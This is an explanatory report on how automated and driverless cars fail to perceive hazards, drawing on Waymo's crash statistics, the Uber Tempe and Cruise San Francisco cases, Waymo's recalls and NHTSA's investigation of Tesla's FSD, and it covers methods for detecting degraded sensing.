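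Simulation can create rare situations on demand. *TeraSim* (2025) ran the planning software of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, through about 6,000 episodes of simulated traffic and estimated one crash every 240 miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. But the software received perfect information about traffic lights and surrounding objects, so the estimate includes no crashes caused by missed objects. A simulation can test perception only if it also reproduces what the sensors would receive, including glare, dirt and odd shapes, which is much harder to get right.

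Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its own system in place of one of the drivers. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The simulations are useful evidence about deaths, which are too rare to study on the road. But they cover crashes that people cause, so they could not reveal a new kind of crash that only an automated car would have.

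A safety case brings such evidence together in a structured argument that the car is safe enough to release. Waymo breaks down the possible hazards, sets acceptance criteria for them, and assesses the evidence before deployment. Road data then help check whether the argument was sound. A safety case can address a hazard before it causes a crash, but only if the developers thought of it.

### Redundancy and shared causes

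Adding a second sensor can greatly reduce the miss rate if the two sensors' errors are independent. Suppose each sensor misses 1 object in 10,000, and the car brakes if either detects it. With independent errors, both miss the same object in 1/10,000 × 1/10,000 of encounters, or 1 in 100 million. At one object per mile, the car would miss an object every 100 million miles on average, which is a little longer than the average distance between deaths on US roads.

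Dense fog, for example, can make both cameras and lidar miss an object. If each sensor misses in 1 in 10,000 encounters, and 1% of those misses have a cause that affects both, shared misses occur in 1 in a million encounters. Independent misses coincide in only about 1 in 100 million. The joint rate is therefore about 1 in a million, a hundred times the rate calculated by assuming that all misses are independent.

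Improving each sensor separately does little to reduce misses that have a shared cause. If engineers removed nine-tenths of each sensor's other misses, the joint rate would still be about 1 in a million. The shared cause can also be in the software, for example if the fusion stage rejects weak reports from both sensors or if neither sensor's training data included the object.

Assuming that sensors fail independently greatly reduces the testing needed. By the rule of three, about 30,000 encounters without a miss are enough to support a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 for one sensor. Directly supporting a rate of 1 in 100 million for two sensors missing together takes 300 million encounters without a joint miss. A developer who tests each sensor separately and multiplies the results avoids nearly all of that work, but has not tested for shared causes of failure.

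### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor?

Tesla relies on cameras for its driving systems, while Waymo combines cameras with lidar and radar. The best argument for cameras alone is that today's cars are limited more by interpretation than by sensing. People drive using their eyes, and road designers make signs, signals and markings to be seen. When a car misses an object, the object is often visible in the camera image, as the Elantra was in Philadelphia. Extra sensors can contradict the cameras, and the software that settles these conflicts can make errors. Cameras are also cheap enough to fit to millions of cars, which can then collect more of the rare scenes the software needs to learn from.

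Those who favour several kinds of sensor argue that sensors working on different physical principles share fewer causes of failure. A lidar pulse reflects off an overturned lorry even if no network has learned to recognise one, so the car can detect a solid object in its lane before identifying it. Extra cameras help when one lens is broken or dirty, but low sun or darkness can degrade several cameras at once while leaving radar unaffected. A camera and its software do not equal human sight and understanding, so people's ability to drive with eyes alone is weak evidence that cameras are enough.

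For a driverless car, the argument for adding another type of sensor seems stronger than the argument for cameras alone, since nobody is there to catch what the cameras miss. The case for cameras alone is better with an attentive Level 2 driver, but the driver's eyes share some of the cameras' weaknesses. NHTSA has investigated Tesla's FSD over crashes in poor visibility. However, the car in Philadelphia had both a camera and radar and still did not brake, so a second sensor is of little use if the software does not act on what it detects.

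Public crash data cannot settle the dispute. As Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) note in *Rise of the machines*, operators other than Waymo publish little or nothing about how far their driverless cars travel. Waymo's results do not isolate the effect of lidar, because the company also restricts where its cars drive and has remote staff to advise them.

### Waymo's driverless record

Waymo's results show that a car can drive without a human supervisor and crash less often than people do, at least on the city streets where it operates. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

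The company counts all crashes in the reports that NHTSA requires of operators, regardless of fault. For the human benchmark, it uses police-reported crashes and mileage from the same areas, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. It raises the benchmark for injury crashes to account for the 32% that people do not report. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which, if anything, favours the human drivers.

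| Crashes per million miles, to June 2026 | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo's cars were in about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected from the benchmark. Chance cannot plausibly explain a gap that large.

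These are company figures, but an earlier set using the same methods was peer reviewed. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published that comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, they found, among other results, 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes than with human drivers.

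Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) read the description of every reported crash from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it. Over 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and Austin had too few miles for a useful comparison.

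Rear-end crashes are the most direct evidence of missed objects, because a car that fails to detect a stopped vehicle will run into the back of it. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead only twice in those 50 million miles, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Jang found a similar pattern across all operators. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind.

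Some of the apparent safety benefit arises because empty cars have no occupants to injure. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty. Jang calculates that this accounts for about 42% of the difference in how often driverless and human crashes cause an injury. Empty cars cannot explain the whole reduction in Waymo's crash rates, though, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes with airbag deployment fell by as much as injury crashes.

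The average human rate used as a benchmark includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so beating it does not show that a car drives as well as a sober, attentive person. The results also do not apply to every road. Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison. In November 2026, California ordered it off the state's freeways after encounters with construction zones, as KTVU reported in *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Waymo has also had to recall its software.

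### What the mileage shows about deaths

Zipper (2026) argued in January, in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, that the question was still open. That is a fair description for deaths, but it is hard to reconcile with the data on injury crashes on the streets where Waymo operates.

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. This rate is higher than the national death rate partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. At that rate, human drivers would average about one fatal crash in 50 million miles and would have none about a third of the time. By the rule of three, the upper bound on Waymo's rate was 6 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate.

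The 271.3 million miles driven by June 2026 are more informative. At the same rate as before, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes over that distance. Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. But its category of serious injury or death includes them, and totals about three. Even if all of these were fatal, that would be half the number expected of human drivers. This is encouraging, but with numbers this small it could still be luck.

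The result also depends on which deaths count. In Dallas in August 2026, a car hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died, according to police quoted in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). A comparison that ignores fault would include such a death. If about six fatal crashes are predicted at the rate of human drivers, observing one would show a lower rate with 95% confidence, but observing two would not.

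## When has a perception error stopped a driverless programme?

Regulators and companies react to particular failures, so they can halt a driverless service even if its crash rate is low. Three of the clearest cases are a death in Tempe, Arizona, that stopped Uber's road tests, an injury in San Francisco that took Cruise's taxis off the road, and repeated intrusions into construction zones that halted Waymo's freeway service. Other failures led only to a software update while the cars kept running.

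### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, under street lights but away from any crosswalk. Uber had fitted the car with a driving system that was still in development, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The car was approaching at about 45 mph, and its radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the collision. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the rest of the sequence from the car's own data.

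| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | – |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | – |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | – |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | – |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | – |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | – |
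| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | – |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | One-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert sounds, gentle slowing planned |

The sensors detected the woman early enough for the car to stop. The car was about 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds beforehand, and it needed roughly 29 metres to stop at 7 m/s², the hardest braking Uber allowed. The problems were in how the software classified her, tracked her and predicted her path. It estimated where an object was heading partly from its earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever the object's class changed. The woman's class kept changing, so the software repeatedly treated her as a new object with no history. It predicted that unknown objects would stay where they were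 and that vehicles and bicycles would continue along their lane. Uber had also not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The software therefore did not predict that she would walk into the car's path until she was almost in it.

Even then the car did not brake. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than a set rate. In an emergency, the system delayed braking for one second, without alerting the operator, while it checked the hazard and calculated another path. Uber built in this "action suppression" because false alarms could otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres, the same trade-off that leads designers to set a high confidence threshold. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. In Tempe it could not, and the car hit the woman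 at 39 mph.

By a rough calculation, removing the delay alone would have cut the impact speed only to about 35 mph, because Uber limited how quickly braking could build up. Without that limit, braking at 7 m/s² from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut it to below 20 mph. More was lost in the roughly four seconds when the software had detected the woman but mispredicted her path.

Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking to be off during tests, which left the operator as the main safeguard. She was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. Less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune (2019), Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one.

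The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and attributed several contributing factors to Uber's inadequate safety culture. Prosecutors later charged the operator but not the company.

Uber stopped all testing on public roads after the crash, and Arizona's governor barred it from testing in the state about a week later. Uber resumed testing on a small scale in Pittsburgh that December. By the time the NTSB reported, Uber had put a second operator back in each car, begun monitoring operators' attention live, and changed the software to keep an object's history when the software reclassified it. Uber told investigators that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact, though such a test is easier to pass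 when the developer already knows what went wrong. In December 2020, Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, a rival developer. That was more than two years after the crash, and the unit's heavy losses probably explain the sale better than the crash does.

### San Francisco, October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), carried passengers in driverless cars in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped, then moved off again and dragged her along the road. She survived with serious injuries.

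The human driver caused the first collision and left the scene. If the Cruise car had stayed where it stopped, the event would probably have resembled the 2026 crash in Dallas, where a car threw a man into a passing Waymo.

The dragging resulted from errors in Cruise's software, which classed the event as a side collision and so made the car pull over, Fortune (2024) reported. The engineering consultancy Exponent found three errors: the car failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and got its own position wrong (Carrier Management, 2024). The car was already in the lane next to the kerb, so it had little reason to move over. It travelled about 20 feet at 7.7 mph. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that a wide-angle camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact to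 the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track her.

This was a silent failure, like the one in Philadelphia, and the software again failed to act on an image of the hazard. But here the harm came from a manoeuvre meant to make the car safe. Pulling over after a minor collision is normally sensible because it clears the lane, but with a person underneath, the car should have stayed still. It had no driver who could get out and look. Fortune notes that the internal investigation could not establish exactly what Cruise's remote staff saw.

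Cruise then failed to give regulators a full account of what happened. Its leaders knew about the dragging by the next morning, according to *Cruise report*, an online outline of the law firm Quinn Emanuel's review for the company. That same morning they met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. The DMV later accused Cruise of failing to disclose in that meeting that the car had pulled forward and dragged the woman. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise relied on a video to show officials what happened, but a poor internet connection disrupted it and staff did not describe the dragging themselves.

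The law firm examined about 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. However, it worked for both Cruise and GM, and did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the review covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's.

On 24 October, 22 days after the crash, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The DMV judged the cars unsafe for public operation, and Cruise acknowledges that the missing disclosure was also part of the reason. Two days later, Cruise halted driverless operation in its other cities. In November it recalled the collision software in 950 cars, but the permits stayed suspended.

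Cruise's chief executive resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission opened investigations, as Smart Cities Dive reported. Cruise never resumed its driverless service after the regulator suspended it. Its owner, GM, ended the programme in December 2024, when it stopped funding the loss-making unit and turned to driver-assistance systems such as its hands-free Super Cruise (Police1).

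### Waymo's recalls, 2024 to 2026

In the United States, a recall is a formal notice to NHTSA that a product has a safety defect. Waymo owns its fleet, so it can repair every car by sending out new software, and it has often done so before filing the notice. Waymo has filed at least eight recalls since the start of 2024. In the table, "perception" means an error in detecting or classifying something, and "behaviour" means a wrong response to something the car had detected.

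| Filed | Cars | What the cars did | Kind of error | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Hit a pickup truck under tow | Prediction | Software update |
| June 2024 | 672 | Hit a utility pole | Perception, plus a gap in the map | Software and map update |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit gates and chains | Perception or behaviour | Software update |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove past stopped school buses | Behaviour | Software update |
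| May 2026 | 3,791 | Drove into a flooded road | Behaviour | Limits on where and when cars drive |
| July 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | Perception, behaviour or both | Freeway pause, then software update |
| November 2026 (two recalls) | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes; failed to stay stopped for police hand signals | Not yet clear | Closed-lane remedy in development |

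The pole crash is the closest to a pure perception error, although the car had detected the pole. The empty Waymo car hit it at low speed while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) explains that the perception system gave the pole a low "damage score" and that the map had no hard road edge between the pole and the driving surface. *The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), a blog post, asks how such a score for utility poles could have got through peer review, simulation and road testing. The question is fair because poles are among the most common objects on a street.

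Waymo's cars collided with gates and chains 16 times between December 2022 and December 2024, and none of the collisions caused an injury. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) gives two possible reasons for the collisions, how the car detected the barrier or how it responded.

The school-bus fault was in how the cars behaved. Waymo had designed them to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. An August 2025 update changed how the software predicted other road users' actions. After that, a car correctly waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Police issued 12 citations, but there were no collisions, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

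In the flood case, the car identified water on a road with a 40 mph limit as potentially impassable, but it slowed and drove on instead of stopping. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the company restricted driving the same day in places and weather with a high risk of flooding. In effect, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain until it could write better software.

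Waymo restricted freeway driving in 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones. In April, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway roadworks in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo said the cars had failed to recognise the zone, given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. It updated the software and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

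The repair did not solve the problem. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" and "recurring incursions" into construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

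Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets but continued its service on city streets. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) describes the order as a change to the company's permit, whereas Cruise had lost the use of its permits altogether. The restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). The two November recalls followed about a week later and covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless cars (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

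### Why some errors led to a halt

Severity could explain most of these cases, but not the freeway ban. The Tempe crash killed someone and the Cruise crash seriously injured someone, while Waymo's filings on the first six recalls record no injuries. The freeway ban, however, followed incidents on US 101 that involved no collision. The DMV acted because of the harm a car could do among road workers.

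The cars in a fleet usually run the same software, so they share its faults. In December 2023 two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup truck within minutes of each other, because both mispredicted how it would move (Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024)). With human drivers, a second such crash would be a coincidence. A shared fault is a good reason to act across a fleet, but it doesn't explain why some fleets stopped and others did not, because nearly every case involved one. Shared software also makes repair easier, because one update can reach every car.

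A quick repair helps a company keep operating, but whether the repair works seems to matter more, and the freeway ban is the best evidence for this. After the collision with the pole, Waymo had new software and a new map in every affected car within 16 days. It took nearly two years from the first listed collision with a gate or chain to release the software it counts as the remedy, and service continued throughout. Cruise recalled its software within weeks and did not get its permits back.

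School bus incidents may become another test of whether a perception error stops a driverless programme. NHTSA opened a query on 6 November 2026 into whether the 2025 fix had worked, and most of the reported incidents came after that fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, while the period after the fix is nearly a year, so the comparison is weaker evidence against the fix than it seems, though the later incidents do show that the fix did not end the problem.

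Companies can also keep running if they can confine a fault to certain roads or weather. Waymo could stop using freeways, or flood-prone roads in heavy rain, and still carry passengers elsewhere. Cruise could not do this, because a collision on any street might require a car to recognise a person underneath it.

Candour clearly mattered for Cruise, since the DMV cited the missing disclosure when it suspended the permits. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo reported the collision to the federal regulator the same day, and NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation while the service continued. But the child had only minor injuries and the car did not drag anyone, so candour cannot fully explain why Waymo kept operating. Disclosure also does not guarantee continued operation, since California banned Waymo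 from freeways after the company had disclosed its construction-zone problem in a recall.

There are too few cases to tell the explanations apart reliably, and Cruise had several problems at once. The explanation that fits best is that a serious injury or a repeated fault prompts regulators to stop whichever parts of the service they no longer trust the company to run safely. That meant freeway driving for Waymo but the whole service for Cruise, because the DMV doubted both Cruise's cars and what the company had told it about them.

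### Why supervised systems usually stay on the road

Uber's testing stopped even though the NTSB put the operator's inattention first among the causes of the crash. Carmakers that sell Level 2 systems, by contrast, have continued to offer them after crashes. Ford's BlueCruise remained available after the fatal crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia, and Tesla has kept FSD in use during NHTSA's investigation of crashes in poor visibility.

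Part of the reason is legal. Under the California DMV's rules (2025), only systems at Level 3 and above need a deployment permit, so the DMV has no Level 2 permit to suspend. NHTSA can act against systems at any level, but establishing the defect needed to force a recall can take years. For traffic offences, police can ticket the driver of a Level 2 car, but California had no equivalent for driverless cars until July 2026, when officers gained the power to send the company a notice of noncompliance (KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*).

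There is a reasonable case for treating partly automated cars and driverless cars differently. The same perception fault should do less harm when a driver is there to correct it. Investigators also need time to find out whether the system or the driver was at fault, particularly when the driver was drunk or on the phone. A robotaxi company has chosen to take over all of the driving, so it is fair to hold it to account at once when its cars fail.

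The case against leniency rests on how drivers behave. The operator in Tempe was paid to watch the road but was distracted for a long time, which the NTSB called "a typical effect of automation complacency". A private owner has less training and usually no supervisor. The pedestrians and other drivers at risk have not agreed to rely on that owner's attention. Leniency also adds to the incentive Koopman sees for companies to declare their systems Level 2.

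Another reason to treat supervised systems more strictly is that pausing them does less harm. If a regulator suspends a Level 2 feature, the owner can still drive by hand, whereas passengers of a suspended robotaxi service have to travel some other way, often with a human driver. If Waymo's lower crash rate holds on the roads in question, a long halt could lead to more injuries than it prevents. That argument is weak for freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles for a comparison and its cars were driving into construction zones, but stronger for the city streets, where California let the service continue.

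On balance, a human supervisor justifies a more lenient response only to the extent that the person catches the system's errors. A manufacturer's decision to classify a system as Level 2 does not show that drivers do this, so a regulator deciding whether to leave the system on the road should ask for evidence of how often drivers notice its mistakes in time.

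## Can a car tell when it cannot see?

A warning from the car would make a supervising driver's job much easier, and a Level 3 driver who is looking away depends on one. To give it, the car needs degradation detection, software that estimates whether the sensors can still see well enough. The car has no correct view of the road to check its own against, so engineers use indirect signs of trouble, some from the sensors and the weather, others from the perception software itself.

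### Signs in the sensors and the weather

The simplest check is for a blocked sensor. When a car is moving, nearly everything in its camera image moves too, so a patch that stays the same for several seconds is probably mud, snow or a sticker on the lens. An iced-over radar receives far fewer echoes than usual. These checks can give minutes of warning when dirt builds up slowly, but none when a lorry throws slush over the camera. They are also worse at detecting thin films that blur the picture without hiding any part of it. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, condensation can form inside Tesla's camera housings, and the system sometimes fails to detect it. Even a clean lens doesn't guarantee that a car can see what is ahead, since the blockage checks on the Ford in Philadelphia gave normal values.

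Image-quality measures estimate how much the camera can make out through a clear lens. The software can measure contrast, sharpness and the share of pixels that bright light has saturated. Fog lends itself to this because contrast falls predictably with distance. Meteorologists define visibility, *V*, as roughly the distance at which a dark object keeps 5% of its contrast against the sky, so at a distance *d* it keeps

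0.05^(d/V)

If visibility is 200 metres, a dark car keeps about 37% of its contrast at 66 metres and only 11% at 150 metres. A partly automated car may have a minute or more to react to fog that thickens gradually, but only a second or two to react to a dust cloud across the road.

Glare is harder to measure because it can spoil a small but important part of the picture. A patch of glare 100 pixels square covers about half a percent of a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel image, so a measure averaged over the whole image would barely change. The patch could still hide the stopped car in the earlier example, which covered 60 pixels at 66 metres. Developers can give more weight to the lane ahead, but then a plain grey road under a grey sky may trigger a false alarm. Low sun can also appear within a fraction of a second, as the car comes over a hill or out of a tunnel.

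Map and weather limits can give the earliest warning. A car that knows its position on a map can issue a takeover request a minute before the motorway ends, and it can refuse to start when the forecast or its own rain sensor shows conditions outside its operational design domain. It will miss whatever is not on the map or in the forecast, such as roadworks set up that morning or a patch of fog in a valley. The software can also misjudge the road. Abbaspour and colleagues analysed this hazard and recommend that developers of hands-off systems set the entry conditions conservatively and cross-check them with different sensors.

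### Signs in the perception software

If the radar receives a strong echo from the lane ahead and the camera software detects nothing there, at least one of them is wrong. The car can warn the driver or slow down without working out which one. At 130 km/h, an echo from 150 metres ahead would give it about four seconds to respond. This check catches problems that affect only one kind of sensor, such as glare, but misses any that affect both.

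Tesla gave up this check between cameras and radar when it began removing radar from its cars in 2021. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes messages in which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued that "radar actually reduces signal/noise" and that cameras alone are safer than cameras with radar. He accepted that a high-resolution radar would help but said none existed, which Electrek disputes. His argument is mainly about combining sensors into a single picture of the road. A radar used only to check the cameras would not degrade that picture, but every spurious echo from a bridge could cause a false warning, so the noise he objects to would still be a problem.

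The confidence scores that help decide whether a car brakes can also serve as warnings, but only if they are calibrated. A calibrated detector that gives 1,000 detections a score of 0.9 is right about 900 of them. Neural networks tend to be overconfident. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the confidence of one image classifier differed from its accuracy by an average of about 17 percentage points. They reduced the gap to about one point by temperature scaling, which divides all the network's raw scores *z* by a single number *T* before converting them to probabilities:

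pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A *T* above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. Developers choose *T* using images whose correct labels they know, so a value that suits clear weather may be wrong in fog. Calibration also has a more basic limit, because the software scores only the objects it reports. A low score therefore identifies a doubtful detection, often while the object is still far away, but not a car that the software has missed altogether.

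Unfamiliar-input detection addresses some of those misses by measuring how much a scene differs from the training data. One method compares the network's internal description of the image with its descriptions of training images. Another uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild ordinary road images, and treats a badly rebuilt image as unfamiliar. Either method might flag an overturned lorry once it is large enough in the image. Neither helps much with a dark saloon car at night, because the car is a familiar object that barely shows up in the camera image. Both methods can also flag strange but harmless things, such as a carnival float in the next lane.

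False alarms were a serious problem for early methods of detecting unfamiliar objects. In *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) tested several methods on photographs containing objects rarely seen on roads, including animals and odd vehicles. The standard baseline flagged a pixel when the network gave no class a high score. When the threshold was low enough to catch 95% of the pixels belonging to unusual objects, it also flagged about 72% of the ordinary ones. Later methods have brought that below 10% on the same photographs. Still photographs cannot show how much warning a driver would get, and the share of pixels flagged does not translate directly into alarms per hour of driving.

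### Experiments on predicting failure

A more direct approach is to train a second model to predict when the driving software will fail. Developers train it on recordings of the software's past mistakes. It can learn combinations of conditions that no simple measure covers, such as a low sun on a wet road. But it learns little about kinds of failure that have not happened yet, and it has fewer failures to learn from as the driving software improves.

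Researchers have therefore also tried to predict failures using only examples of normal driving. In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2020) let neural networks steer a car round simulated tracks and added rain, snow, fog and darkness until it crashed or left the road. They trained autoencoders to reconstruct images from ordinary laps and set the alarm threshold from the reconstruction errors on those laps, which let them choose the expected false-alarm rate in advance. The monitor predicted 77% of the failures, up to six seconds ahead.

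Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) used the same simulator in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*. One of their methods trains several copies of the driving network separately and treats disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. This method detected most failures several seconds ahead with no false alarms.

These results show that useful early warning is possible, at least when the failure develops slowly. In both experiments, the main danger was that the car would drift off the track in bad weather, and the signs of trouble accumulated over several seconds. A car that misses a stopped vehicle on a clear night may show no such signs. Its steering stays correct, and the copies of the network may all make the same mistake because they were trained on the same data. A simulator also has far less visual variety than a public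 road, so zero false alarms in simulation is weak evidence that false alarms would be rare in everyday use.

### What a warning is worth

A simple model shows how much a monitor can contribute. Let *c* be the share of perception failures that the car flags in time, *h* the chance that the person handles a flagged failure, and *u* the chance that the person catches an unflagged one. The share of failures that nobody handles is

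c(1 − h) + (1 − c)(1 − u)

Suppose the car flags 90% of its failures (*c* = 0.9) and the person handles 98% of those (*h* = 0.98). These values are invented. Of every 1,000 failures, the car flags 900, and the person fails to handle 18 of them. The other 100 are silent. A supervising driver who catches 80% of silent failures (*u* = 0.8) misses 20, for a total of 38 unhandled failures, or 3.8%. A driver who is looking away (*u* = 0) misses all 100, for a total of 118, or 11.8%.

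| Share of failures flagged in time, *c* (invented example, *h* = 0.98) | Unhandled, supervising driver (*u* = 0.8) | Unhandled, driver looking away (*u* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 51% |
| 0.9 | 3.8% | 11.8% |
| 0.99 | 2.2% | 3.0% |

For the driver looking away, silent failures account for 10 of the 11.8 percentage points of unhandled failures. Perfect takeovers would only reduce the total to 10%, so better alarms and handover displays can achieve little until the car detects more of its own failures. The car would have to flag about 98.2% of them for this driver to do as well as the supervising driver does when it flags 90%. If the car misses one object every 10,000 miles, as in the earlier example, and flags 90% of its misses, the supervising driver leaves one unhandled about every 260,000 miles and the driver looking away leaves one about every 85,000 miles.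 Most of these unhandled misses would still do no harm.

The comparison's main weakness is that it assumes the same *h* for both drivers. A supervising driver already has the road in view when the warning comes, while a driver who is reading has to look up, work out what is happening and take hold of the wheel, so *h* is very unlikely to be equal. If *h* were 0.9 for the driver who is reading, the unhandled share would rise from 11.8% to 19%.

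The model also treats *c* and *u* as independent, though they probably are not. Failures that the car does not flag may be harder than average for people as well; low sun, for example, dazzles drivers too. A better monitor may also lead drivers to watch less. Raising *c* from 0.9 to 0.95 should reduce the supervising driver's unhandled share from 3.8% to 2.9%, but if the driver watches less and *u* falls from 0.8 to 0.62, the benefit disappears.

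### NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's FSD

The largest public inquiry into whether a car can detect when it cannot see well concerns Tesla's camera-only Full Self-Driving (FSD). NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024, after four crashes in which FSD was on and the car entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian and another caused an injury. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) covers about 2.4 million vehicles and describes the possible defect broadly, as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility.

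On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. By then it had narrowed the question to whether FSD detects that its cameras are impaired and warns the driver in time. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal, and lists six more incidents for review. In the crashes investigators examined, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed further similar crashes, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

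In the model's terms, the car either failed silently or flagged the failure too late for the warning to count. NHTSA suspects that the drivers may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they were responsible for stepping in. Koopman points out that SAE's definition of Level 2 does not require a warning. NHTSA is nonetheless treating the lack of a timely one as a possible safety defect.

The crashes cannot show what *c* is for FSD, because if the system warned in time and the driver took over, there was no crash to investigate. Nor does the count of nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles give the failure rate, particularly since Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all such crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting. The cases do show that the monitor failed in ordinary conditions. NHTSA's definition of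 reduced visibility excludes rain that the wipers can clear and darkness that the headlights can deal with.

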